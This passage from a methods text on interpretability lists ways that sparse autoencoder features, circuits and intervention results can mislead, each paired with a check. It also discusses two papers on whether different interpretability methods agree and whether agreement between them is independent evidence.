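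| The label fits, but training did not produce the feature | Train an SAE on an untrained network of the same design | Features with the same labels are just as common |
| The method has adapted to particular words | Test new vocabulary and new templates | The effect disappears |
| A trained map joins unrelated directions | Train it on an implausible target | It works about as well |
| The circuit is one of several | Repeat the search and test each circuit on the other's sentences | A circuit without the component works equally well |
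| The result depends on one intervention | Use a second method | The two disagree for no known reason |

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* found that two interventions, setting neurons to zero and replacing their activity with activity from other inputs, led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons. Some disagreement is expected for early-firing features, because the second method cannot detect them when the two sentences have the same opening.

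Agreement between methods can also be weaker evidence than it seems. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, started from the hypothesis that models store a sentence as a sum of words bound to roles, such as "chef" bound to "object". From a single such approximation, they constructed linear probes, SAEs and activation patching that worked about as well as the standard versions. If these methods all depend on the same structure in a model's activity, they may also fail together when that structure is absent. Changing the words in the input and measuring the prediction is a more independent check, because it requires no assumption about how the model stores them.
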